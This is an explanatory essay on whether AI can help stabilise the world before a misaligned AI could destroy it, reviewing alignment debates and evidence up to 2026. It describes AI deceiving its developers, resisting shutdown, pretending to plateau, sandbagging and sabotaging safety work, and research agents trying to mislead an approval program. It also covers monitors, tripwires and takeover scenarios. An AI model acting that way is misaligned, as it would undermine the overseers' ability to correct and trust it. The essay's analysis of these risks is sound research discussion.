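Some problems may therefore not appear until late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If we guess that deception is about average in how early it appears, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. This is only a guess from one example. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the serious ones and produce them in a form whose solutions still work later.

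In a 2022 essay, Soares gives a further reason to expect A to be low. He thinks that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to work far outside its training, in fields such as physics, biotechnology and psychology, but its alignment won't. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Similarly, evolution shaped people to have many descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than starting to aim for as many descendants as possible.

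He explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as many separate facts about counting apples rest on the laws of arithmetic. Nothing similar pulls a system towards the particular goals its developers intend. In his fictional example, a company trains its AI to let people switch it off, and the training works in every game and simulation. Then the AI becomes much more capable and begins to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it is off.

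Evolution is a single case, and it supports more than one conclusion. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* argued that human brains reliably come to care about real things such as dogs, so some learning process can make minds care about the world outside them. Rob Bensinger answered that everyone already agreed this was possible, and that the hard part is choosing in advance exactly what the mind will care about. Developers can also test and adjust their systems, which evolution couldn't do, and Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance.

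### The time between human-level and world-ending AI

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky estimated that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that destroys the world if someone turns up its computing power. He said he held this view less firmly than some of his others. Soares similarly thinks that people will probably kill themselves by accident within a few years of having AGIs unless there is a pivotal act.

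Even a harmless AI at the start of this period might not be much use. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI about as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He usually regards the gap between them as very small, so he would expect AI progress to close it quickly.

Useful work also takes time for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that AGI companies could build a prototype self-driving system if they tried, but that their technology would become able to destroy the world before anyone was allowed to sell self-driving cars on the mass market. Regulators would have serious questions about putting such a new technology on the roads, whereas a misaligned AI would act without waiting for their approval.

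"Less than five years" covers a wide range, though. Three months would leave time for almost nothing that involves governments, while four years would be enough for a good deal of safety research and perhaps an emergency treaty. The estimate supports the case that the danger comes first only if the true figure is near the bottom of the range, or if people waste most of the time.

### Why gradual progress might not help

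Jan Kulveit thinks much of this argument depends on a sharp division between weak systems, which can't kill anyone or help much, and strong ones, which can do both. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), he argues that if AI improves continuously, there will be systems in between. Some would be capable but bad at planning how to kill everyone, and some would try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers could learn from these early failures and use one generation of aligned systems to help align the next.

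A reader replied to Kulveit that the argument doesn't require a sudden jump. Useful abilities still have to arrive before dangerous ones, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee that order. If AI passes D before P, gradual progress could make things worse, because the world spends longer with systems that can destroy it but can't yet protect it. In the worked example, the leader spends two months in that position, and would spend ten months there if progress were five times slower.

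This seems right but incomplete. Slower progress can raise A because it gives researchers more time and better systems to study, but it doesn't change whether P is above or below D. If people learn how to align dangerous systems from the early failures Kulveit describes, an act could be safe because the system is aligned, even though no weak act exists.

Progress can also be gradual and still too fast for anyone to respond. One commenter imagined a new learning algorithm that takes an AI from nothing to the level of a preschooler in one day, and to superintelligence the next. Kulveit thought sensible developers would be watching and stop training at about human level, perhaps because a smaller disaster had already frightened them. Someone else pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to plateau there until it was strong enough to win.

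Some people reply to Soares that a large actor, such as a government, would have a slightly weaker AI first and could use it to keep any one AGI from taking over. Soares answers that evolution was also continuous, yet humans suddenly flew higher and faster than any other animal and carried more cargo. But no other species trailed humans by a few months and copied their methods, as AI developers often do with their rivals.

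The dispute about A continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* notes that several reviewers couldn't see why lessons from weaker AI shouldn't apply to superintelligence. (FOOM is slang for an AI explosively improving itself.) The sceptics argue that if each system is only slightly ahead of the last, developers can adjust its alignment as they go.

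#### Why defence might lag behind

The commenter who imagined the two-day rise to superintelligence also restated the disagreement as a question about two thresholds, the point at which an AI could kill everyone and the point at which people and their AI could perform a pivotal act. Kulveit would rather aim for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The commenter agreed that this would be desirable, but said that before an uncontrolled AI could attack, people would need defences against nanobots, plagues, and attempts to trick or hack countries into nuclear war. They would also need to protect the power grid, military equipment, ecosystems and public information.

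The commenter gave several reasons why people might not have these defences in time. Some defences may be technically harder than the attacks. Some require countries to cooperate and to spend money on threats that haven't appeared yet. Unlike an uncontrolled AI, people defending themselves have to respect laws and public opinion, and they can't fully trust their own AI. To protect nuclear weapons from hacking, for example, an army might have to give an AI access to the computers that control them, which the commenter doubted any army would do.

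If each of seven such defences has an independent 90% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all seven are ready is about 48%. The commenter thought people would probably survive the failure of any one defence except the one against nanobots, and allowing for this puts the chance of survival at about 80%. But the defences probably aren't independent, since a government that neglects one is likely to neglect others.

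These reasons apply to stabilising acts as well as to defence. Someone who wants to protect the world has to reach every dangerous project, do little harm, and often get permission, while a misaligned AI needs only one method that works. This gives some reason to expect P to be above D when both depend on the same technology. The reason is weaker when people carry out most of the act and the AI only helps, because P then depends on what the AI can add to human effort, while D depends on what an AI can do against human opposition.

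The reader who replied to Kulveit thought the best way to argue for a safe pivotal act was to name at least one. Someone proposing an act wouldn't need to prove it would work, only to believe it was reasonably likely to. Others could then say whether they doubted that the act would be useful enough or that the AI would be harmless.

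## The case that stabilising acts can come first

People who think AI can help save the world before it can end it usually reply to Yudkowsky by questioning his picture of how AI develops, rather than by naming one decisive act. They argue that the pivotal threshold (the least ability a stabilising act needs) is lower than he thinks, that the danger threshold (the least ability a misaligned AI needs to cause an existential catastrophe) is higher, or that the alignment limit (the most capable system developers can still align) is higher.

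### Abilities that come apart

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that an AI could be brilliant at mathematics without the other traits that usually accompany that talent in people. He thought mathematics was much more about recognising patterns than running a company is. A chief executive also needs long-term memory, motivation, the ability to reflect on their own thinking, and coherence over long periods.

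Ngo thought evolution gave people both their drives and their ability to cope with unfamiliar things. Our ancestors had to act constantly to survive, and they couldn't pass on what they had learned through their genes. Each child had to work out the world afresh, which made people good at handling things they had never met. Yudkowsky agreed. He thought that without the drives evolution gave people, an AI might be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do various reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

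If Ngo is right, an AI could be far better than humans at science and still be below the danger threshold. Yudkowsky replied that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. When Ngo said that a scientist needs to influence the world much less than a chief executive does, Yudkowsky compared this to asking the 16th century for a single mRNA vaccine, which is hardly easier than asking for a hundred million because both need the same science and equipment. Similarly, an AI that can plan one experiment may have most of what it needs to plan a takeover. The comparison explains his view well, but it assumes that most of the difficulty is in learning to plan at all and that larger plans then take little extra ability, which is what Ngo doubted.

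Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about self-awareness. Yudkowsky said that a system might be able to do science without a model of itself, yet be so close to having one that training could produce it by chance, especially if such a model were even slightly useful. Ngo answered that an AI was very unlikely to develop one without strong pressure in training.

#### What Yudkowsky conceded about mathematics

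Human mathematicians pursue goals, such as proving a small theorem on the way to a larger one. Yudkowsky thought a machine could get its direction from a separate search program, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing itself. The search program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that isn't an agent, though he said he could be wrong.

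He said he would switch to working on such a prover if anyone found a pivotal act that needed only machine-checkable proofs. But he knew of none, and he saw no significant overlap between proving theorems and helping with alignment.

A theorem prover probably wouldn't lower the pivotal threshold by itself, but it might raise the danger threshold. Carlsmith suggests that if AI could formally verify enough of the world's code as secure, it could radically improve cybersecurity. A misaligned AI would then find it harder to escape or steal computing power. The proofs would offer protection only if people had specified the right properties, and they wouldn't stop an employee from handing over a password. They also wouldn't stop rival developers, though they might give everyone more time.

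#### How the two sides read the record in 2026

About four years after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, one LessWrong user reread it and compared it with what had happened since. The user still agreed with most of it, but thought the comparison with red and blue cars had "turned out to be wrong" in the way that matters. AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training environments for particular tasks, and a model trained on one skill improved at that skill much faster than at others. The user argued that if skills carried over easily, companies could train models mostly on cheap mathematics problems and the models would become good at law and programming too.

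A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's claim was about AIs useful enough to save the world, and that he had never denied that narrow systems such as chess programs are possible. The commenter thought special training could push a skill only a little ahead of a model's general level, and that models trained as software engineers had also become good lawyers. Someone else agreed more with the user, because they had seen skills carry over less from the newer kinds of training than they had thought possible.

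Nobody in the discussion had figures for how much improving one skill improves others, and participants noted that people at AI companies rarely talk about it. Even if skills can improve separately, companies choose which ones to train. The commenter pointed out that companies had made AI best at software development and AI research, which are among the skills a cautious person would most like it to lack. Ngo's argument therefore shows at most that a safe and useful mix of abilities is possible, but someone would still have to fund its development.

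### Many small contributions

A stabilising act seems to need a very capable AI partly because people imagine one system doing the whole job. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano rejects this picture, though he agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this could happen in an abrupt coup, and that getting the world not to build such AI is a difficult political problem.

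The fifth of his numbered disagreements calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period in three ways:

- They could advance alignment research, which would raise the alignment limit.
- They could convincingly demonstrate the risk. This might bring in governments, whose power would reduce what the AI itself has to contribute.
- They could use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If other AIs have already taken the easy profits and secured the badly protected computers, a misaligned AI needs more ability to get as far.

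"No particular act needs to be pivotal in order to greatly reduce the risk," he wrote. Carlsmith later called this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Together, the acts would still have to make a lasting difference, since a world that is safer for five years may be just as exposed in the sixth. Some acts may also cancel each other out, as a commenter suspected in 2026. For instance, a tool that finds security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

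#### Whether help arrives in time

Christiano's seventh disagreement with Yudkowsky is most directly about what comes first. He thought Yudkowsky had probably underestimated how useful AI would be before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected AIs to make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing improvements, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could do that, he expected them to be greatly speeding up alignment research too. He accepted that AIs might still fail to solve alignment if humans couldn't. But he thought their help with alignment research undermined the argument that self-improving AI would quickly reach a lethal level, because AI would not only be speeding up the research that makes it more dangerous.

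Suppose solving alignment takes 20 years of research at today's pace and building a world-ending AI takes 30. If AI assistance then doubles the pace of both every year, researchers do one year's worth of work in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. They solve alignment after about 4.3 years, and somebody can build the dangerous AI after about 4.9. Alignment still comes first, but the ten-year gap has shrunk to seven and a half months. If AI starts helping with alignment research one year later than with the dangerous research, researchers solve alignment almost four months after somebody can build the dangerous AI.

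A delay like that is quite possible, because alignment research may be harder to automate. One reviewer of Christiano's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, thought training data for it might be harder to produce. In the 2026 discussion, someone claimed that automated safety research had done better so far in published results, partly because many of its experiments need less computing power. Someone replied that those results weren't typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

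In his nineteenth disagreement, Christiano argued that checking is usually easier than inventing, and that this also applies to an AI's contributions to alignment. The argument is convincing for a better chip, which engineers can test, but less so for a claim that a future system won't betray people once it can, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

#### Dividing up the work

In the fifteenth disagreement, Christiano expected developers to train early systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine their abilities in large technical projects that would involve many humans at first. Each AI would need less ability than one that had to invent nanotechnology alone, and people would have many chances to notice a mistake.

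The LessWrong user who reread *AGI Ruin* thought this had predicted very well how companies trained models in 2026 and how leading scientists used them. A critic answered that the user was mainly considering fairly mundane scientific advances, whereas a pivotal act requires people to trust an AI to design and carry out something drastic. The critic also doubted that companies would keep people closely involved once AIs were far more effective than their human researchers.

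People may also be limited in how far they can divide the work. They can check a formal proof one step at a time, but the reviewer on the Alignment Forum thought most reasoning can't be checked that way. To follow a complicated new argument, a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking, which nobody can learn from one small piece. If alignment depends on arguments of this kind, someone has to understand the whole argument, and that someone might have to be an AI.

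### Gradual progress

People need time with AIs of middling strength to benefit from many small contributions, and Kulveit expects gradual progress to provide that time. In *Continuity Assumptions*, he imagined developers regularly testing a model on "tripwires", tasks designed to show whether it deceives people. If the ability to deceive grows continuously, developers would see some clumsy lies before the model could deceive people well enough to kill everyone. They could then slow down or stop, and show other people the evidence. He counted thirteen points in *AGI Ruin* that depend wholly or partly on sudden jumps.

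Christiano agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could still learn from experiments and failures before then. He also thought they would be unlikely to miss a system's growing abilities, because training constantly rewards AIs for doing impressive things and so weeds out those that hold back. He expected that before an AI could build nanotechnology, an earlier one would have done something slightly less impressive.

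The reviewer on the Alignment Forum found an exception. If developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one where data is scarce, it could fail on purpose in the second field without training correcting it. This matters here because there are almost no examples of successfully aligned superintelligences.

#### Steady ability and sudden danger

A commenter in 2026 pointed out that danger may not grow steadily even if ability does. Suppose an AI's ability starts at −50 and rises by one point a month, but it poses no danger until its ability passes zero. The developers will see harmless systems for fifty months. If they conclude that their safety methods work, they may find that the next few models are dangerous, even without an unusual leap in ability. Kulveit's tripwires avoid this problem only if they measure something that changes before the AI becomes dangerous,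 such as clumsy attempts to deceive, and the AI doesn't learn to hide it.

Progress can also speed up abruptly without a jump in ability. The reviewer considered a model in which AI's ability feeds back into AI research, so that ability grows ever faster and becomes infinite at a particular date. AI designed specifically to improve itself might follow a similar curve that starts lower but later overtakes the first. In a made-up example, ability after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*) on the first curve and 0.2/(6 − *t*) on the second. The curves meet after five years, when both equal 0.2. Ability then starts growing five times as fast, though it doesn't jump, and the date at which it becomes infinite moves from year 10 to year 6. Real growth would hit limits long before infinity, but developers who relied on the first curve would still have badly misjudged how much time they had left.

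#### Why the speed of progress affects the concept

The same reviewer thought the idea of a pivotal act makes more sense if AI progress is fast. If one developer builds transformative AI while nobody else is close, whatever that AI does will determine the future. If progress is slow, several developers will have similar systems and each advance will spread through the economy before the next one arrives, so no single act is likely to matter as much. The reviewer preferred to talk about an "AI defence system" against misaligned AI, a term that leaves open what form the protection takes. But an AI would still have to be aligned and capable enough to run it.

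Christiano himself may have become less confident of slow progress. According to a commenter in the 2026 discussion, he had recently put the probability of a slow takeoff at only 40%. He defines a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The 40% estimate is second-hand, and a takeoff that fails this test could still take years.

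A user who reread Yudkowsky's essay said that no sudden leap of the kind he warned about had happened by 2026. The user thought developers only had to carry their safety methods from each model to the next, even though AI was already doing a lot of AI research. A critic was not surprised, because human involvement and the models' inability to judge their own work over long periods were still slowing that research. The record therefore fits both views. If smooth progress up to that point was 95% likely on the gradual view and 70% likely on the sudden one, someone who started out 50% confident in the gradual view should now be about 58% confident in it.

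### The industry an AI depends on

A misaligned AI might also need more than the ability to kill everyone, since it depends on people to run the power stations. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that it also depends on people to make chips. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is not written down, and engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience.

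A superintelligence might be able to work all this out. However, it couldn't be confident it had got it right without practising, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its aims. It could persuade or force the existing workers to help, but it would need a great many of them, in several countries. Robots with hands as good as a person's would make its task much easier, though it would still have to learn the particular skills.

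A reader objected that this argument makes the AI's problems look harder than they are, because it was made without seriously trying to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader thought an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question was how long. Chips alone might not hold it back for long. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, a sixth of them will still work five years after production stops. An AI that could manage with so few would have five years to learn to make more, provided it could keep the electricity on, which is probably the more urgent problem.

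The argument raises the danger threshold only for an AI that cares about its future. Suppose an AI needs an ability level of 60 to kill everyone, 70 to carry out a stabilising act, and 75 to survive without people. People could then use an AI for the stabilising act before a prudent misaligned AI was ready to kill them, but a reckless one could still attack at 60. AI Impacts acknowledges this possibility and compares it to murder-suicide. It also points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

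Reckless AIs could be a problem even if they are rare. If ten misaligned AIs reach that level, and each has an independent 10% chance of not caring about its own survival, there is a 65% chance that at least one doesn't care. A prudent AI could also seize control and keep people alive to work for it. Any protection people get from being needed will shrink as companies automate mines, power stations and factories.

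### A useful range of ability

*AI for AI safety* combines several of these ideas in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot". In this range of capability, AIs could radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the alignment problem, if people can get them to do the work, but they can't disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken.

He describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AIs help build still more capable ones. In the other, AIs that people can use safely make it possible to use stronger ones safely. They could do this by improving safety methods, or by helping people measure the risk or hold back development when necessary. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

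People can widen the sweet spot by taking precautions. Suppose that, on a scale of ability, AIs become useful enough at 55 and could disempower humanity at 65, and their ability rises by 5 points a month. People then have two months to use them. Better security that raises the upper limit to 75 gives them four months, and also halving the pace of development gives them eight. But if AIs instead triple the pace of AI research, the wider range lasts only about forty days.

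If people can manage only one long pause, Carlsmith thinks it would be more useful in the sweet spot than earlier, because AIs could do a great deal of safety work during it. A later pause would mean working with systems that could already take over. But he warns against relying on this plan. Practising restraint early might make it easier later, and a plan to race ahead and pause at the last moment should make people sceptical that anyone will pause in time.

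Carlsmith isn't sure that a sweet spot exists. AIs might become able to disempower humanity before they are useful enough. Even if they don't, the range of capability between the two points might be too narrow to matter. People might also be unable to tell good safety work from bad, or AIs might sabotage safety work while working normally on everything else. One commenter objected that Carlsmith's model can make it look as if only one developer matters, when humanity's survival depends on how every developer behaves. A careful company that stays in the sweet spot for a year doesn't keep its competitors there. To do that, it would have to use its AIs for the monitoring, negotiation and enforcement that Carlsmith also lists, or persuade a government to do so.

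#### Too weak to rebel, too weak to help

Joe Rogero's *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025) argues that an AI able to solve alignment would notice its own misaligned goals. It would have to be good at understanding and reconciling competing values, because human instructions always contain conflicts and trade-offs. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs. A weaker system would be more likely to get stuck, or to be confidently wrong and lead people into disaster.

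Rogero gave a 2% chance that AI companies would find and maintain a capability level at which an AI could solve alignment but would fail to notice and act on its own misalignment. He thought they would rush past any such level. Another reader put the chance at 11%.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to use AIs safely even if they are misaligned, replied that he imagined people getting useful work even from AIs that knew they were misaligned. Ryan Greenblatt, whose thought experiment Rogero was criticising, accepted that AIs able to automate all safety research could probably also take over the world if people deployed them widely for several years without strong precautions. He still hoped to get a lot of help from weaker AIs under close control, though not enough to automate all the research.

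Greenblatt's larger hope was to align the stronger AIs. He thought this might be much easier for AIs just capable enough to do the research than for AIs far more capable than humans. They wouldn't need to share all of humanity's values, but they would have to reliably try to do what people intended, even on work that is hard to check. Rogero answered that nobody can engineer specific goals into weak AIs either, and that partial alignment makes a more capable system basically no safer until the problem is very nearly solved.

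Greenblatt's larger hope therefore depends on the alignment limit being high enough to include AIs that can do safety research, not on the pivotal threshold being below the danger threshold. Whether the limit is that high depends on how hard alignment is. Another commenter, Simon Lermen, compared alignment to digging through sand that might have bedrock underneath. Plenty of ordinary AI labour would clear the sand, but more of it wouldn't get through the bedrock if that takes a breakthrough of genius.

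Carlsmith notes that AIs may become able to help with different tasks at different levels of ability. They might, for example, be able to help governments coordinate before they can do alignment research, which would favour acts that rely on agreement and enforcement. But he worries that AIs will be able to automate the research that makes AI more powerful long before they can do much for safety.

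## Which abilities have arrived first

Both sides of the dispute predicted which abilities AI would gain first, and by December 2026 people could check some of those predictions. Nobody has shown that any AI has reached either the pivotal or the danger threshold. The evidence concerns separate skills that a stabilising or destructive act might use, such as proving theorems or breaking into computers.

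### Mathematics

The clearest gains are in mathematical proof. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems for testing AI systems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the best score to 97.6%, which its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%. That score is for a corrected set of problems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the corrections probably explain only part of the rise.

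OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the answers to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's test of GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI hadn't seen.

AI has also helped to settle famous open questions. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it he had developed with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematics library certified the proof the next day.

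This is close to the sealed theorem prover in Arbital's fictional conversation. People had chosen the theorem long before, a program checked the proof, and no person has read all of it. Bob's question about how such a machine would save the world still applies. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so they are now better supported. But according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

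An OpenAI model also proved that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. In 2021, Yudkowsky couldn't find a pivotal act that needs only machine-checkable proofs, and none of these proofs provides one.

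He was alarmed all the same. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him as saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. When he said earlier that a superhuman theorem prover could be fairly safe, he was imagining a narrow machine steered by a separate search program. Claude is a general-purpose system, so its skill at mathematics might indicate what else it can do. The article also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

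Provers could still help with defence by verifying the world's software, as Carlsmith suggested, but only if what they prove is what people meant them to prove. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, with a version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code is probably a valid solution anyway.

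A similar mismatch in a power station's software could be much more serious, because the computer might prove that a program meets a formal requirement without covering what the engineers cared about. Experts could quickly confirm that Alpöge had proved the right theorem, partly because Lean's library already contained a statement of it, but nobody has an agreed statement of everything a power station's software should and shouldn't do.

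Mathematical skill is also useful to attackers. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic spent $100,000 running Claude Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in cryptography and found some. Whoever finds such a weakness first can repair it or use it to read other people's messages.

The published successes don't show how often AI fails. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. Willison noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but hadn't said how many others it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Experts also told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly crediting them.

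OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI in science, puts that month's release at 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. AI can now prove a great many things with little help, but the most impressive case, the Riemann proof, took months of repeated work, with an expert mathematician guiding Claude and choosing the direction.

### Alignment research

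Better alignment research would help people stabilise the world more directly, because it would raise the alignment limit. Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether AI can do such research, although both used Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and answering disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on one fault at a time, in a small model that anyone can download. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

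A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 33%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

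The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to design a method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the agents could test and revise their methods while the people got one attempt. The agents' best method was also selected from about 150. If all 150 had been equally good, and the measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the luckiest one would have looked about eight points better than it was. The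 success on fresh tests makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole result.

AI agents can matter even if they don't consistently match people, provided they are cheap enough. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person, so a company could try far more ideas with agents.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a test of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small example of one generation of AI helping to align the next, which Kulveit hoped would happen. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the test covered only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix.

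The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. The figure leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

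Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 of AI use, and chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They scored one agent-written paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

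The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their main problem was poor judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent and papers that didn't meet their own standards.

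Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

The two main experiments used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Chen's agents found out after every attempt whether they had improved, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what counted as an answer. Some of the most important alignment work is of the second kind, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns of errors in such work that nobody notices.

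Chen and colleagues chose their problems to avoid this difficulty. They warn that some faults have no tests yet, either because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. Others may appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment on them would be slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than ability, for which feedback is easier to get. Christiano predicted that AI would make many useful contributions before it could do everything. That looks right so far, but these contributions have come on the problems that are easiest to measure.

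### Research that makes AI more powerful

Much of the research that makes AI more powerful does come with a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases of agents beating human experts on such tasks, including training a small language model more efficiently. They also mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. That claim is hard to assess because OpenAI didn't include it in the 81-page safety report on the model.

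Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own research and development Claude "leads". The figure for August 2026 was 26%, yet the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. These findings are compatible because, even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would still take 74% as long, making progress only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

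Faster AI research could help a careful developer extend its lead, but if every developer speeds up equally, everyone has less time to prepare. Carlsmith feared that AI would automate capabilities research well before safety work. So far AI seems to be good at the measurable parts of both and poor at the rest, although more of capabilities research may be measurable.

### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI systems on a simulated network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AI completed every step in three of ten runs in one test and in six of ten in a later one. Ten runs per test are too few to be sure that this apparent rapid improvement is real. If the true success rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 37% of the time.

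Even the lower rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Five independent attempts give an 83% chance of getting in at least once if each has a 30% chance of success, and a 99% chance if each has a 60% chance. Real attackers may do worse, because a failed attempt can alert the people defending the network.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and has given the model its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The rating is a serious warning about cyberattacks, but an AI could be extremely good at those and still be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. These abilities are not confined to simulations, since AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

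Hacking could help with a stabilising act too. Herd's reluctant AGI owners, for example, would have to sabotage rival projects through their software. A less drastic, defensive use is to have an AI find security flaws so that people can fix them before anyone else finds them. Anthropic's search for cryptographic weaknesses could work this way if the people who can repair them hear about them first.

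Much then depends on how long defenders have the best AI to themselves. Suppose an AI finds 1,000 serious flaws and engineers fix half of those remaining each month. After a three-month head start, 125 are left, and an attacker might need only one. After ten months, about one is left. A short period of restricted access can therefore leave defenders exposed unless they can install repairs as quickly as AI finds flaws. Power stations and hospitals often can't, because they have to test a change before relying on it.

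### Biology

In biology, an AI's knowledge can far exceed what people can do with it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. People naturally worried that such a system could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

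Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks they attempted tasks that together modelled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

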